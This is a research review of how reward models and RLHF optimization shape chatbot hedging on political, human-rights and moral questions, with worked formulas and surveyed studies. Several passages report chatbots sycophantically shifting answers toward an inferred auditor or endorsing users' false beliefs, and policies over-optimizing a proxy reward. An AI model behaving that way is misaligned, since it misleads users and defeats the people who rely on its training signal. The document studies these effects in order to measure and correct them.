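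Some newer work builds political balance into the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) constructs reward models from separate rubric scores whose weights a developer can change, and tests them on 2,000 questions about 25 political topics. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a judge rates an answer's framing from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward peaks at 3. A second score, for helpfulness, gives little credit for fence-sitting. This design scores political lean and hedging separately, but it could still penalize hedging unevenly if the judge were better at detecting it in answers favoring one side.

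None of this shows whether reward models penalize directness more on the left or on the right. Fulay and colleagues scored plain partisan statements but not hedged versions of them. In a reward model with the lean they found, hedging could still change scores by the same amount on both sides, as it does for scorer A.

### Which side chatbots hedge more

Studies have compared how much chatbots hedge on different political positions, but they measure the chatbots' answers, not reward scores. A chatbot may hedge more on one side because of its base model, the example answers it was trained on, or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it), even if the reward model scored both sides equally.

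Chatbots' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) used three sets of political questions to test six chatbots that leaned left by default. When the prompt identified the asker as a conservative Republican, their answers moved to the right, and the chatbots that had leaned furthest left tended to move the most. Their default answers are therefore not evidence of a fixed preference, let alone of one in the reward.

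In the largest comparison of hedging, *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write passages for and against positions on 14 topics, in 16 languages. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated hedging from 1 to 5 in a sample of 12,318 matched pairs. Passages arguing against a position scored 0.43 points higher on average than passages arguing for it.

The gap was in the same direction in every model and every language. Across models, it ranged from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Cohere's Aya Expanse. Across languages, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.71, with English and German well above the average. The models also refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as for one, although three models accounted for most of the refusals.

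Amayuelas and colleagues read a dozen pairs on which two judges had disagreed about fairness, and found that models had failed to argue the "against" side properly in several ways. Some responses listed the requested arguments and then rebutted each one. Others gave a balanced answer instead of taking the requested stance, or attributed the arguments to distortion or stereotype.

However, the political direction of the "against" side varied by topic. The models argued against environmental and gender policies, which is usually a conservative position, but also against national identity, defense operations and religious practice, which is more often a progressive one. The study reports the hedging gap by model and by language, averaged over all 14 topics. A breakdown by topic would show whether the gap of 0.43 has a political direction. It would have none if models hedged criticism of gender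 policies and criticism of the military equally.

The prompts may also have contributed to the gap. Prompts for supportive passages used "supporting", "advocating for", "in favor of", "defending" and "promoting". The wording for opposing passages included "questioning", "challenging" and "critical of", which invite a more tentative passage than "against" does. It is also harder to argue confidently against healthcare access or democracy than for them, and a passage criticizing a policy may have to describe the policy's benefits first, which the judge could count as acknowledging the other side. A cleaner test would compare only "against" with "in favor of", on topics where both sides have many supporters.

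### Hedging on human rights

Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, studied questions on which hedging is much harder to justify. They turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 23 questions, such as whether a group should have the right to be free from slavery or to seek asylum. They asked seven models each question about 205 national and stateless ethnic groups. The researchers hold that these rights apply to everyone, so the right answer is "yes" for every group.

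An answer counted as hedged if it brought in an opposing view, even briefly, unless it did so only to refute that view. Two LLM judges had to agree that the answer was hedged. In one published example, a model asked about one group's right to return to its country answered "Yes" and cited international law. When asked about another group, it called the matter complex and included a section of arguments against, mentioning national security and illegal immigration.

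This hedging is close to moral equivocation, but it was rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups, GPT-4.1 for 10.7%, and the other five models for 2.4% to 7.8%. No model hedged on slavery or torture, and the models hedged most on the right to take part in elections. For the worst-affected groups, some models hedged on 6 of the 23 questions.

Javed and colleagues report that hedging depended significantly on the group in four of the seven models. The evidence is very strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro but weak for the other three, whose p-values are between 0.015 and 0.036. A standard correction for testing seven models would require a p-value below about 0.007, which only Gemini 2.5 Pro meets. The statistical test is also unreliable when hedged answers are this rare.

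The study also concludes that a group's identity matters more than whether it is stateless or affected by conflict, but most of that difference could be a statistical artifact. The conclusion is based on Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, which was above 0.2 for identity and mostly below 0.1 for the other characteristics. V tends to be larger when there are more categories. With 205 groups and about 4,700 answers per model, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.21 for identity, compared with roughly 0.01 for a yes-or-no characteristic such as statelessness.

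Rewording the questions had a clearer effect. Adding "Given their history" to the start made all seven models hedge more, and in each model the amount of hedging depended significantly on which group the question was about. Hedging was less often tied to the group when the questions asked whether a group should be *denied* a right.

This study shows that a chatbot can give a direct verdict for one group and a hedged one for another, even when the same principle settles both cases. GPT-4.1 answered nearly all the questions without hedging, so an average hedging rate would hide this difference. The groups are national and ethnic, so the results don't show a preference for the left or the right. It is also unknown whether the reward models behind these chatbots scored direct and hedged answers differently.

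### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's method for measuring political bias also compares matched requests. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics in American politics. Each pair asks for the same kind of work from opposing positions, for example a persuasive essay for each side or a funny story that makes each side's point. An LLM judge, originally Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates the responses on three qualities:

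- **Even-handedness:** whether the two responses are similarly helpful
- **Opposing perspectives:** how much each response hedges or acknowledges counterarguments, from 1 to 5
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to do what each prompt asks

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* converts hedging ratings into a percentage by first adding up the probabilities that the judge gives to ratings of 4 and 5 for each response. It then averages the two responses' totals in each pair and applies a cutoff of 0.5.

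Averaging the two essays' scores hides which side was hedged more. Suppose the judge gives a left-leaning essay a 0.9 probability of being heavily hedged and the matching right-leaning essay 0.3 (both numbers are invented). The average is 0.6, and the pair counts as acknowledging opposing perspectives. Swapping the two numbers would give the same result, so a chatbot that hedged only right-leaning essays could get the same published score as one that hedged only left-leaning essays.

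Even-handedness is a better measure of unequal treatment because the judge compares the responses directly and may detect that only one has disclaimers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the earlier Opus 4.8 was more likely to attach disclaimers to one side or treat the other more fully, but it doesn't say which side got the disclaimers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that by September the model scored 98.3% on even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

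A high even-handedness score doesn't rule out unequal hedging. Amayuelas and colleagues adapted the same method, and their judge rated Mistral Large even-handed on 98.8% of pairs, but the model still hedged 0.29 points more on the "against" side. Kimi K2 was even-handed on only 84.8% of pairs but had a smaller hedging gap of 0.16. The judge also accepts pairs in which the model declines both requests, so a model can pass by treating both sides equally badly.

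The hedging percentage is also hard to interpret as a measure of quality. Anthropic treats a higher figure as better in its system cards, and on the company's website Opus 5 reached 75.8%, against 59.5% for Opus 4.8. But only ratings of 4 and 5 count toward the percentage, and a 5 means the response is so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Someone who asked for a persuasive essay might not consider such a response better. The percentage also depends on the judge. Anthropic had to lower the cutoff for Claude's hedging ratings from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5's.

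The company acknowledges other limits, including the focus on American politics and on single responses instead of conversations. But its prompts and grading instructions are public, so other researchers could keep the two hedging ratings separate, label each prompt as left or right, and subtract one side's rating from the other's.

Anthropic says it has used reinforcement learning since early 2024 to train its models toward written character traits. One of these traits is to "discuss different perspectives without expressing personal opinions or taking sides" on topics such as abortion and gun control. The wording treats left and right alike, but the scorer that applied it may not have. For example, it might have accepted a left-leaning statement as common sense and penalized a right-leaning one for taking sides, or the reverse.

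### Measuring the difference on a reward model

No published study appears to have measured $D_{\text{pol}}$ on a reward model, though the relevant scores may exist somewhere in work on another subject.

Human raters could plausibly create such a difference. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people rated AI answers on political issues without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was around 0.75 when the answer argued for the participant's own side and below 0.5 when it argued for the other. If most of the raters behind a reward model lean left, more of them will disagree with a right-leaning answer than with a left-leaning one. If hedging makes disagreement easier to accept, it would then raise the scores of right-leaning answers more. Mostly conservative raters would have the opposite effect.

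To test this, researchers could start with Fulay and colleagues' public dataset, write a neutral question for each pair of statements, score both statements as answers to it, and score them again with "I think" in front. If $D_{\text{pol}}$ had a standard deviation of 2 points across pairs (an invented figure), 13,855 pairs would give a margin of error of about 0.03. The real margin would be somewhat wider because many pairs cover similar topics.

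The test would need some pairs in which the left opposes a proposal, such as a tax cut or a larger defense budget. Otherwise, a reward model that scores hedging higher in arguments against a proposal than in arguments for one, whichever side makes them, could appear biased against the right.

Settled moral questions need the same check. The verdict that the foreman was wrong to lock the exits sides with workers against management, and both sets of reward models in Fulay and colleagues' study scored left-leaning statements about labor unions higher. A reward model might therefore score that verdict highly because of the side it takes, not because it is direct. Researchers could pair it with an equally clear case against workers, such as strikers who knowingly block an ambulance on its way to a dying patient. If adding "I think" lowers the score of "The foreman was wrong" but raises the score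 of "The strikers were wrong", the reward model favors more caution about workers' wrongdoing than about management's.

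## How optimization amplifies a small preference for hedging

If raters prefer hedged answers to unhedged ones 55 to 45, the corresponding gap in reward is only 0.20 points. Training against a reward model with that gap can turn a chatbot that hedges occasionally into one that hedges most of the time.

The arithmetic behind this applies to any kind of question. The relevant experiments cover everyday instructions, users' false factual beliefs, prompts that mention race or gender, and moral dilemmas. None of them rewarded hedging on settled moral questions.

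### From a score gap to a change in behavior

When training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy has a simple form. Rafailov and colleagues prove this standard result on the way to DPO:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's starting probability grows or shrinks by the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

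To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result into the training objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

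Now take a hedged and a direct version of the same answer. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{hedged})}{\pi^*(\text{direct})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{hedged})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{direct})} \times e^{\delta/\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the hedging effect. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of hedging by $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarization. A hedging effect of $\delta = 0.20$ multiplies the odds of a hedged answer by 7.4 at the first setting and by 1.5 at the second. The multiplier depends only on the ratio of $\delta$ to $\beta$, so $\beta$ values are not directly comparable between projects that scale their scores differently. With no penalty ($\beta = 0$), the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead.

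### A worked example with settled and contested questions

Suppose raters compare matched pairs of answers, half to contested questions, like the one about assisted dying, and half to settled questions, like the one about the locked fire exits. In this invented example, they choose the hedged answer 80% of the time on contested questions and 30% of the time on settled ones. A reward model that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of question learns the average rate, 55%, and adds 0.20 points to every hedged answer.

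*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the same averaging for a different hidden condition, stress among raters. Random variation in their choices averages out as the data grow, but a consistent bias in one direction remains. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and has no data on how stress changes ratings.

If the starting policy hedges on 30% of settled questions, its odds of hedging are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies those odds by 7.4, to about 3.2. The trained policy hedges on 76% of settled questions, even though raters preferred the direct verdict 70% of the time.

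A reward model that distinguishes the two kinds of question learns a gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ for contested questions and $\ln(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$ for settled ones. The table shows how often the best policy hedges under each reward model if the starting policy hedges 30% of the time on both kinds of question.

| $\beta$ | Same bonus everywhere, either kind | Separate gaps, settled | Separate gaps, contested |
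|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 16% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 7% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 76% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Optimization amplifies whatever difference in reward the reward model has learned between hedged and direct answers. If the model has learned separate differences for settled and contested questions, optimization nearly eliminates hedging on the settled ones. Strong optimization becomes a problem when the reward model gives hedging the same bonus regardless of the question.

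The sign of the learned gap matters more than its size. If the reward model distinguished the questions just well enough to learn that raters choose the hedged answer 45% of the time on settled ones, the policy would hedge on about 5% of them instead of 76%. The mix of questions can also change the sign. If 40% of the questions in the data are contested, raters choose the hedged answer 50% of the time on average, and the bonus for hedging disappears. If 30% are contested, the average falls to 45%, and the policy hedges on only 5% of contested questions, even though raters liked hedges on those.

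Several of the example's assumptions are unrealistic. Real reward models read the prompt, so few would completely ignore the kind of question. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum that the 76% figure describes, so that figure is not a forecast. The example also assumes that hedging is unrelated to anything else that affects the score.

An LLM judge could make the gap much larger than 0.20. Human raters who lean slightly toward hedges still choose the direct answer 45% of the time, but a judge with the same lean might choose the hedged version in nearly every matched pair. If it did so every time, a larger gap would always fit its labels better. After Liang and colleagues trained a model by DPO on GPT-4V's labels for image questions, the model's hedges became 2.3 times as common. Some of that increase may reflect amplification, though the labels may not have been the only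 cause.

Best-of-n selection can also amplify a preference for hedging, but how much depends on how the answers differ in other ways. If they are otherwise tied, the user sees a direct answer only when all n are direct. With four answers and a starting hedging rate of 30%, the chance of seeing a hedged answer is $1 - 0.7^4$, again 76%. If other qualities make the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, a 0.20-point advantage for hedging rarely decides which answer is selected. Even with 16 answers, the hedging rate rises only to about 38%.

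### Three targets that raters' choices could set

Whether the policy has gone past what raters intended depends on what their choices are supposed to determine:

- **Matching their choice shares:** The policy hedges on 30% of settled questions and 80% of contested ones.
- **Giving the majority's choice:** It never hedges on settled questions and always hedges on contested ones.
- **Following the developer's rule:** It hedges where the developer wants it to, and raters' choices are only evidence of how the rule applies.

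Whether this amplification counts as an error depends on the standard. Hedging on 76% of settled questions exceeds the first two targets and violates any rule that requires plain verdicts on such questions. On contested questions, 76% is slightly below the raters' share. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the reward model with separate gaps comes very close to the majority's choice but is far from the choice shares.

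Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model should give each answer as often as raters prefer it. They note that if 51% of raters prefer one answer, training without a penalty produces only that answer and ignores the preference of the other 49%. Even with a perfect reward model, the usual penalty doesn't solve this, because it reproduces raters' shares in general only if $\beta$ is 1 and the starting policy gives every answer the same probability, which no language model does. In the worked example, a policy that starts at 30% with a $\beta$ of 1 ends at 16% when the raters' share is 30%, and at 63% when it is 80%.

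Their remedy replaces the penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability over many answers. At a $\beta$ of 1, it reduced the KL divergence between a Llama 2 model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. The new term wouldn't fix a reward model that treats all questions alike, because the policy would then match the pooled rate and hedge on 55% of settled questions.

Matching shares makes some sense for the question about assisted dying, where the minority may have a point. It makes less sense for the question about the foreman, because a user who asks whether it was wrong to lock the exits gains nothing from a 30% chance of a hedged reply.

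The majority's choice can also conflict with the developer's rule. Suppose raters applied an instruction about humility too widely and chose the hedged answer 60% of the time on settled questions. A model that always followed the majority would then hedge on every such question, even if the developer wanted verdicts.

### The classic experiments on over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a policy is optimized too far against a reward model. Having people rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold model's score.

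The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it also fit values up to 60,000.

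Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training but over-optimized by about the same amount. The penalty for drift didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers caution that this could depend on their settings.

Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices as the gold standard, and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted their results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so they might also overuse hedge words, which are another simple feature. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tries to predict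 how much quality optimization can achieve, and cites Gao and colleagues' experiments as the closest empirical forerunner.

In the original experiments, picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6. In the worked example, going from 30% to 76% hedging takes only 0.45, and hedging every time takes 1.2. Because hedged answers were common to begin with, the policy can make them far more common without moving far from where it started. A KL penalty loose enough to allow other improvements will probably allow this as well.

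If the proxy's errors were only independent, well-behaved random noise, the gold score would grow more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Because it did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must have contributed. A bonus for hedging on settled questions would be a systematic error rather than random noise.

An average over all questions might not reveal that error. Suppose we score the answers in the worked example by the raters' own gaps, which are −0.85 for a hedge on a settled question and +1.39 for one on a contested question. When hedging rises from 30% to 76% on both, quality falls by 0.39 points on settled questions and rises by 0.64 on contested ones. The overall average rises by 0.12, so a developer who tracked only that number would see progress. If the policy had started out hedging on 80% of contested questions, the average would have fallen by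 0.08 because there was less to gain on those questions. The developer would see the problem in both cases by tracking settled questions separately.

### Testing whether the gap predicts the change

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the same reweighting formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study agreement with users' false beliefs. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

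They then applied best-of-n selection to another model's answers. Sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and decreased on the others. The experiment covers factual questions and doesn't measure hedging, but the same mathematics applies to any habit that a policy's answers may or may not show.

Their analysis also covers the case where hedging is related to other parts of the score. Under weak optimization, a habit spreads if it is positively correlated with the score among the starting policy's answers. Hedging could therefore become more common even if the reward model gave it no bonus, just because the policy's hedged answers tended to be longer or more thorough. Under strong optimization, hedging can spread even if hedged answers score lower on average, because a few of them score exceptionally high. A content-controlled test can't predict either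 effect because it measures only the bonus for the hedge itself.

### A small bonus that grew during training

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that training a chatbot for helpfulness also made it more sensitive to irrelevant details about people. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the person mentioned is black or white, or a woman or a man. In 1,737 of the pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the difference shouldn't affect the answer.

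The researchers first used a Skywork reward model to score identical answers under both versions of a prompt. Scores were about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. That constant difference had no effect on training, because their algorithm, GRPO, compares only answers to the same prompt. But answers also scored higher under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with those advantages would be chosen only 52% and 54% of the time, compared with 55% in the hedging example.

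They then trained a small Qwen model against this reward model for 1,000 steps. The Qwen model's reward rose on separate prompts that didn't mention race or gender, so it apparently became more helpful in general. But its yes-or-no decisions about people differed more by race and gender after training, and LLM judges scored its answers lower on all four measures of equal treatment. One of the four covers whether warmth, formality, directness and hedging stay the same across groups, though the published scores don't report hedging separately.

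Before training, the reward model gave similar scores to the answers written for each group, once the researchers had swapped words like "she" and "he". After training, it clearly preferred the answers written for the group in the prompt.

Four methods meant to encourage the model to treat both versions alike each reduced the growth in bias, but none stopped it. The two that scored answers under both prompts, which counteracts the bonus directly, kept the reward model's preference for own-group answers lowest. This supports the idea that the small bonus drove much of the change.

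Part of the increase may have occurred because the starting model was unusually neutral. It had learned from 10,000 conversations that never mentioned a person, so any training on prompts about people might have made it somewhat more sensitive. The result also depends on the test, since ordinary training appeared to reduce bias on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes.

The penalty for drift was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001 on rescaled scores. The formula's optimum at that setting is probably far beyond what 1,000 steps can reach, so the length of training limited the change more than the penalty did. The same would apply to hedging in a run with a weak penalty or none.

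### A reward that made moral answers more categorical

The formula works in both directions, so a reward that favors firm language should reduce hedging. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports this effect on moral questions.

The team took 156 dilemmas from novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky, and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism. The same model then judged every pair of arguments in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's choice changed with the order. Arguments that won more often earned a higher reward, with a deduction for being longer than the others.

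This reward favored "must" and "should" more than any other feature of wording that the researchers measured. An increase of one standard deviation in these words was associated with an increase of only 0.12 in an argument's advantage over its rivals. Yet when the model returned to the same dilemmas later in training, its use of these words had risen by 1.01 standard deviations, or 0.26 after adjusting for its longer answers. It used concessions such as "though" and "even if" less often.

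The researchers then tested the model on other moral questions, including requests for personal advice. Some of the measures rely on the model's own ratings, which they checked with a larger Gemma model.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect answers to requests for advice, own rating | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Indirect answers, larger model's rating | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
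| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing, own rating | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Accepted the user's framing, larger model's rating | 54.3% | 58.6% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more direct and more consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. It still sided with the narrator almost as often, it accepted users' assumptions more readily, and it did slightly worse on the fables, the only one of these tests with clear right answers. A developer who rewarded directness to reduce moral equivocation could get verdicts that are more confident but no more reliable.

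Counting words would have misrepresented this change. "Can", "may" and "might" became more common under four of the five ethical viewpoints, even as the answers became more direct. An argument can use these words and still end in a firm verdict.

The instructions probably help explain why this reward favored firmness. The model had to give a "clear, principled, and justified recommendation", and the judge had to consider whether an argument helps to resolve the issue. An argument that presented both sides without making a recommendation would have failed at the task. In contrast, Zheng and colleagues didn't instruct their judge to consider whether an answer commits to anything. The researchers who used this reward didn't try other instructions, so this explanation remains untested.

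Even a weak preference for directness could explain the fall from 25.5% to 6.2%, which multiplies the odds of an indirect answer by about 0.19. Under the formula, with the study's $\beta$ of 0.02, a gap of only −0.03 points would produce that change. The real gap was probably larger, since training lasted just 48 steps and didn't include the advice questions.

Training also didn't have to teach the model a new skill. Putting four examples chosen to discourage sycophancy in the untrained model's prompt cut its rate of indirect answers to 0.1%. This fits the reweighting formula, in which training changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce.

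The study trained only one size of model, with one run per version, and no people rated the model's arguments. Indirectness fell in both Gemma models' ratings, but those ratings often differed on individual answers. Because the model judged its own answers throughout training, the results don't show whether a separate judge would have rewarded the same style.

The dilemmas were also designed to be hard, so training made the model more categorical on questions where some hedging may be appropriate. A model trained with a reward like this one would probably give a plain verdict about the foreman, but it might give an equally plain one about assisted dying.

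## What happens when the preference is removed from the reward

Correcting a reward model that scores hedged answers higher, then repeating the training, tests whether the reward model causes a chatbot's hedging. If it does, the retrained chatbot should hedge less. If the chatbot hedges just as much, the cause is probably elsewhere, perhaps in the base model or the example answers.

No study seems to have corrected how a reward model scores hedged answers, trained a chatbot on the corrected rewards, and then counted the chatbot's hedges. Some researchers have corrected the scoring of hedged answers without training a chatbot on the result, and others have trained chatbots on corrected rewards without counting hedges. Leng and colleagues came closest. Training on their corrected rewards brought chatbots' stated confidence nearer to the chatbots' actual accuracy on factual questions. The evidence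 below comes mostly from factual questions and general chat, and none of it covers settled moral questions.

### Projecting out the hedge

Fein and colleagues corrected the penalty for doubt that they had measured on factual questions. Their method doesn't retrain the reward model:

1. Set aside some questions from each benchmark, 500 in most cases, and write the answers in two versions, "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".
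2. Run both versions through the reward model and record its activations at the last token. These are the numbers from which the final layer computes the score.
3. Average the activations of the hedged answers, subtract the average for the direct ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction $p$.
4. When scoring any new answer, first remove the part of its activations $h$ that lies along $p$:

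$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose the final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the activations $h$, $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. If $d$ is the average difference in activations between hedged and direct answers, the hedging effect on the questions from step 1 is $H = w \cdot d$. Since $d$ points along $p$, the projection removes $d$ entirely, and $H$ becomes exactly zero.

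The algebra works whether $H$ was negative or positive, so the same method should remove a reward for hedging as well as a penalty. The algebra guarantees this only on average, and only for the answers used to find the direction. Fein and colleagues tested the method on a penalty, and nobody seems to have tried it on a reward model that favors hedges. A direction found from trivia also might not match the one that separates "The foreman was wrong" from "I think the foreman was wrong".

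The table shows the effect on new questions, as simple averages over the five reward models and four benchmarks.

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated directly | 17% | 60% |
| Hedged right answer beats a direct wrong one | 44% | 66% |
| Direct right answer beats the hedged version, on questions the reward model had ranked correctly | 92% | 65% |
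| Direct right answer beats the hedged version, on questions it had ranked incorrectly | 81% | 40% |

After the correction, hedging the right answer changed each model's average accuracy by less than 4 points.

The last two rows are the most encouraging because the corrected reward models usually preferred direct wording when they could identify the right answer and hedged wording when they couldn't. School mathematics was a partial exception. Skywork's Qwen-based 8B model still preferred the direct version 61% of the time on the questions it had misranked.

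Deleting a single direction can make a reward model more discerning. The projection removes only the average shift that a hedge causes and leaves the part of the effect that varies from answer to answer. That part apparently contains some information about whether the reward model identifies the answer as right, which the large uniform penalty had hidden. Reward models can also identify wrongdoing in short, clear cases, so something similar might happen with moral verdicts, but that is a guess.

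Removing too much can destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues also removed the directions for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, and varied the strength of the correction. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had identified the right answer. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen-based 8B model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama-based one. At half strength, the correlation for the Llama-based model stayed at 0.35. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation was below 0.06 for all five reward models.

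Removing the hedging direction had little effect on accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points for four of the models and fell from 26.4% to 24.2% for the old OpenAssistant model. In 257 cases the correction changed which answer a reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as somewhat more uncertain than the ones they replaced (3.29 against 2.40 on a 10-point scale), so the correction has some effect outside the question format used to derive it.

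However, accuracy doesn't show how far apart the scores are. In one Skywork model, the average lead of chosen over rejected answers shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2 after the correction. When training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, dividing every gap by four has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's weight, $\beta$, by four. A policy trained on the corrected reward model would change less in every way, and it might hedge differently for that reason alone. A fair experiment would rescale the corrected scores before training.

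### Teaching the reward model with new pairs

Another approach is to retrain the reward model on preference pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for vagueness and the other four features they studied. They took pairs from the reward models' own training data in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

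The extra training reduced how often reward models disagreed with the human majority by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already favored structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering ones less often, so the extra training overcorrected.

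When the unwanted feature appears only in the rejected answers of the new training pairs, the reward model learns that the feature is always a fault. That may be fine for vague answers to research questions. But if researchers added hedges only to rejected answers, the reward model would learn to mark down useful hedges, such as a radiologist's "possible fracture", along with needless ones, such as "the foreman was possibly wrong". Many reward models already penalize doubt on factual questions, and this would increase the penalty.

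*RewardExplainer* looks for biases before correcting them. It trains a language model to describe the feature that led a reward model to score one of two answers higher. It checks the description by adding that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. To find biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers sampled 50 pairs. They kept a description only if the reward model's ranking differed from the human choice and both rewrites changed the score as expected.

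Two of the six resulting biases concern certainty and seem to point in opposite directions. One favors assertive wording, and the other favors precise statements of uncertainty. The paper illustrates both with a question about a system whose accuracy should be around 70%, give or take 2 points. The assertive version changes "You can expect" to "You should expect". The other version adds that the writer has "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate.

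The question doesn't support that confidence figure, so a reward model shouldn't reward it. An answer that mentioned the 2-point variation would express justified uncertainty. In a broader summary of its preferences, based on 100 pairs, the same reward model favors answers that point out uncertainty, missing information or false premises before giving a definite answer. The paper doesn't include this preference among the six biases or report the size of its effect.

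The researchers then added the biases they had found to rejected answers and retrained three reward models. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 8.5 points. Most of this gain came from the extra training itself, since training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy by 0.6 to 6.0 points. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, one model gained 1.7 points and the other two lost 1.3 and 0.4. None of these scores measures the effect on hedging separately. For RM-Mistral-7B, the new pairs discouraged both assertiveness and precise uncertainty, so the retrained model could score hedged answers higher or lower than before.

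### Editing the final layer

BiasReducer, the method of Liu and colleagues, lists hedging and confidence as separate attributes, along with length, verbosity, formatting, emoji use and sycophancy. It changes only the weights $w$ that turn activations into a score. For each attribute $a$, it finds the direction $C_a$ in which activations vary with that attribute, and subtracts some of the weight along it:

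$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this has the same form as Fein and colleagues' projection, applied to the weights instead of the activations. A $\lambda$ below 1 removes part of the dependence, and one above 1 starts to reverse it. BiasReducer uses the $\lambda$ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points.

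The hedging edit may be less precise than most of the others. BiasReducer learns the other six attributes partly from rewritten answers, but it learns hedging only from automatic measurements of ordinary answers, where hedges can appear alongside other features. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of training that uses rewrites to teach each attribute's direction, the method's accuracy at detecting whether a rewrite had increased or decreased an attribute fell from 0.99 to 0.75.

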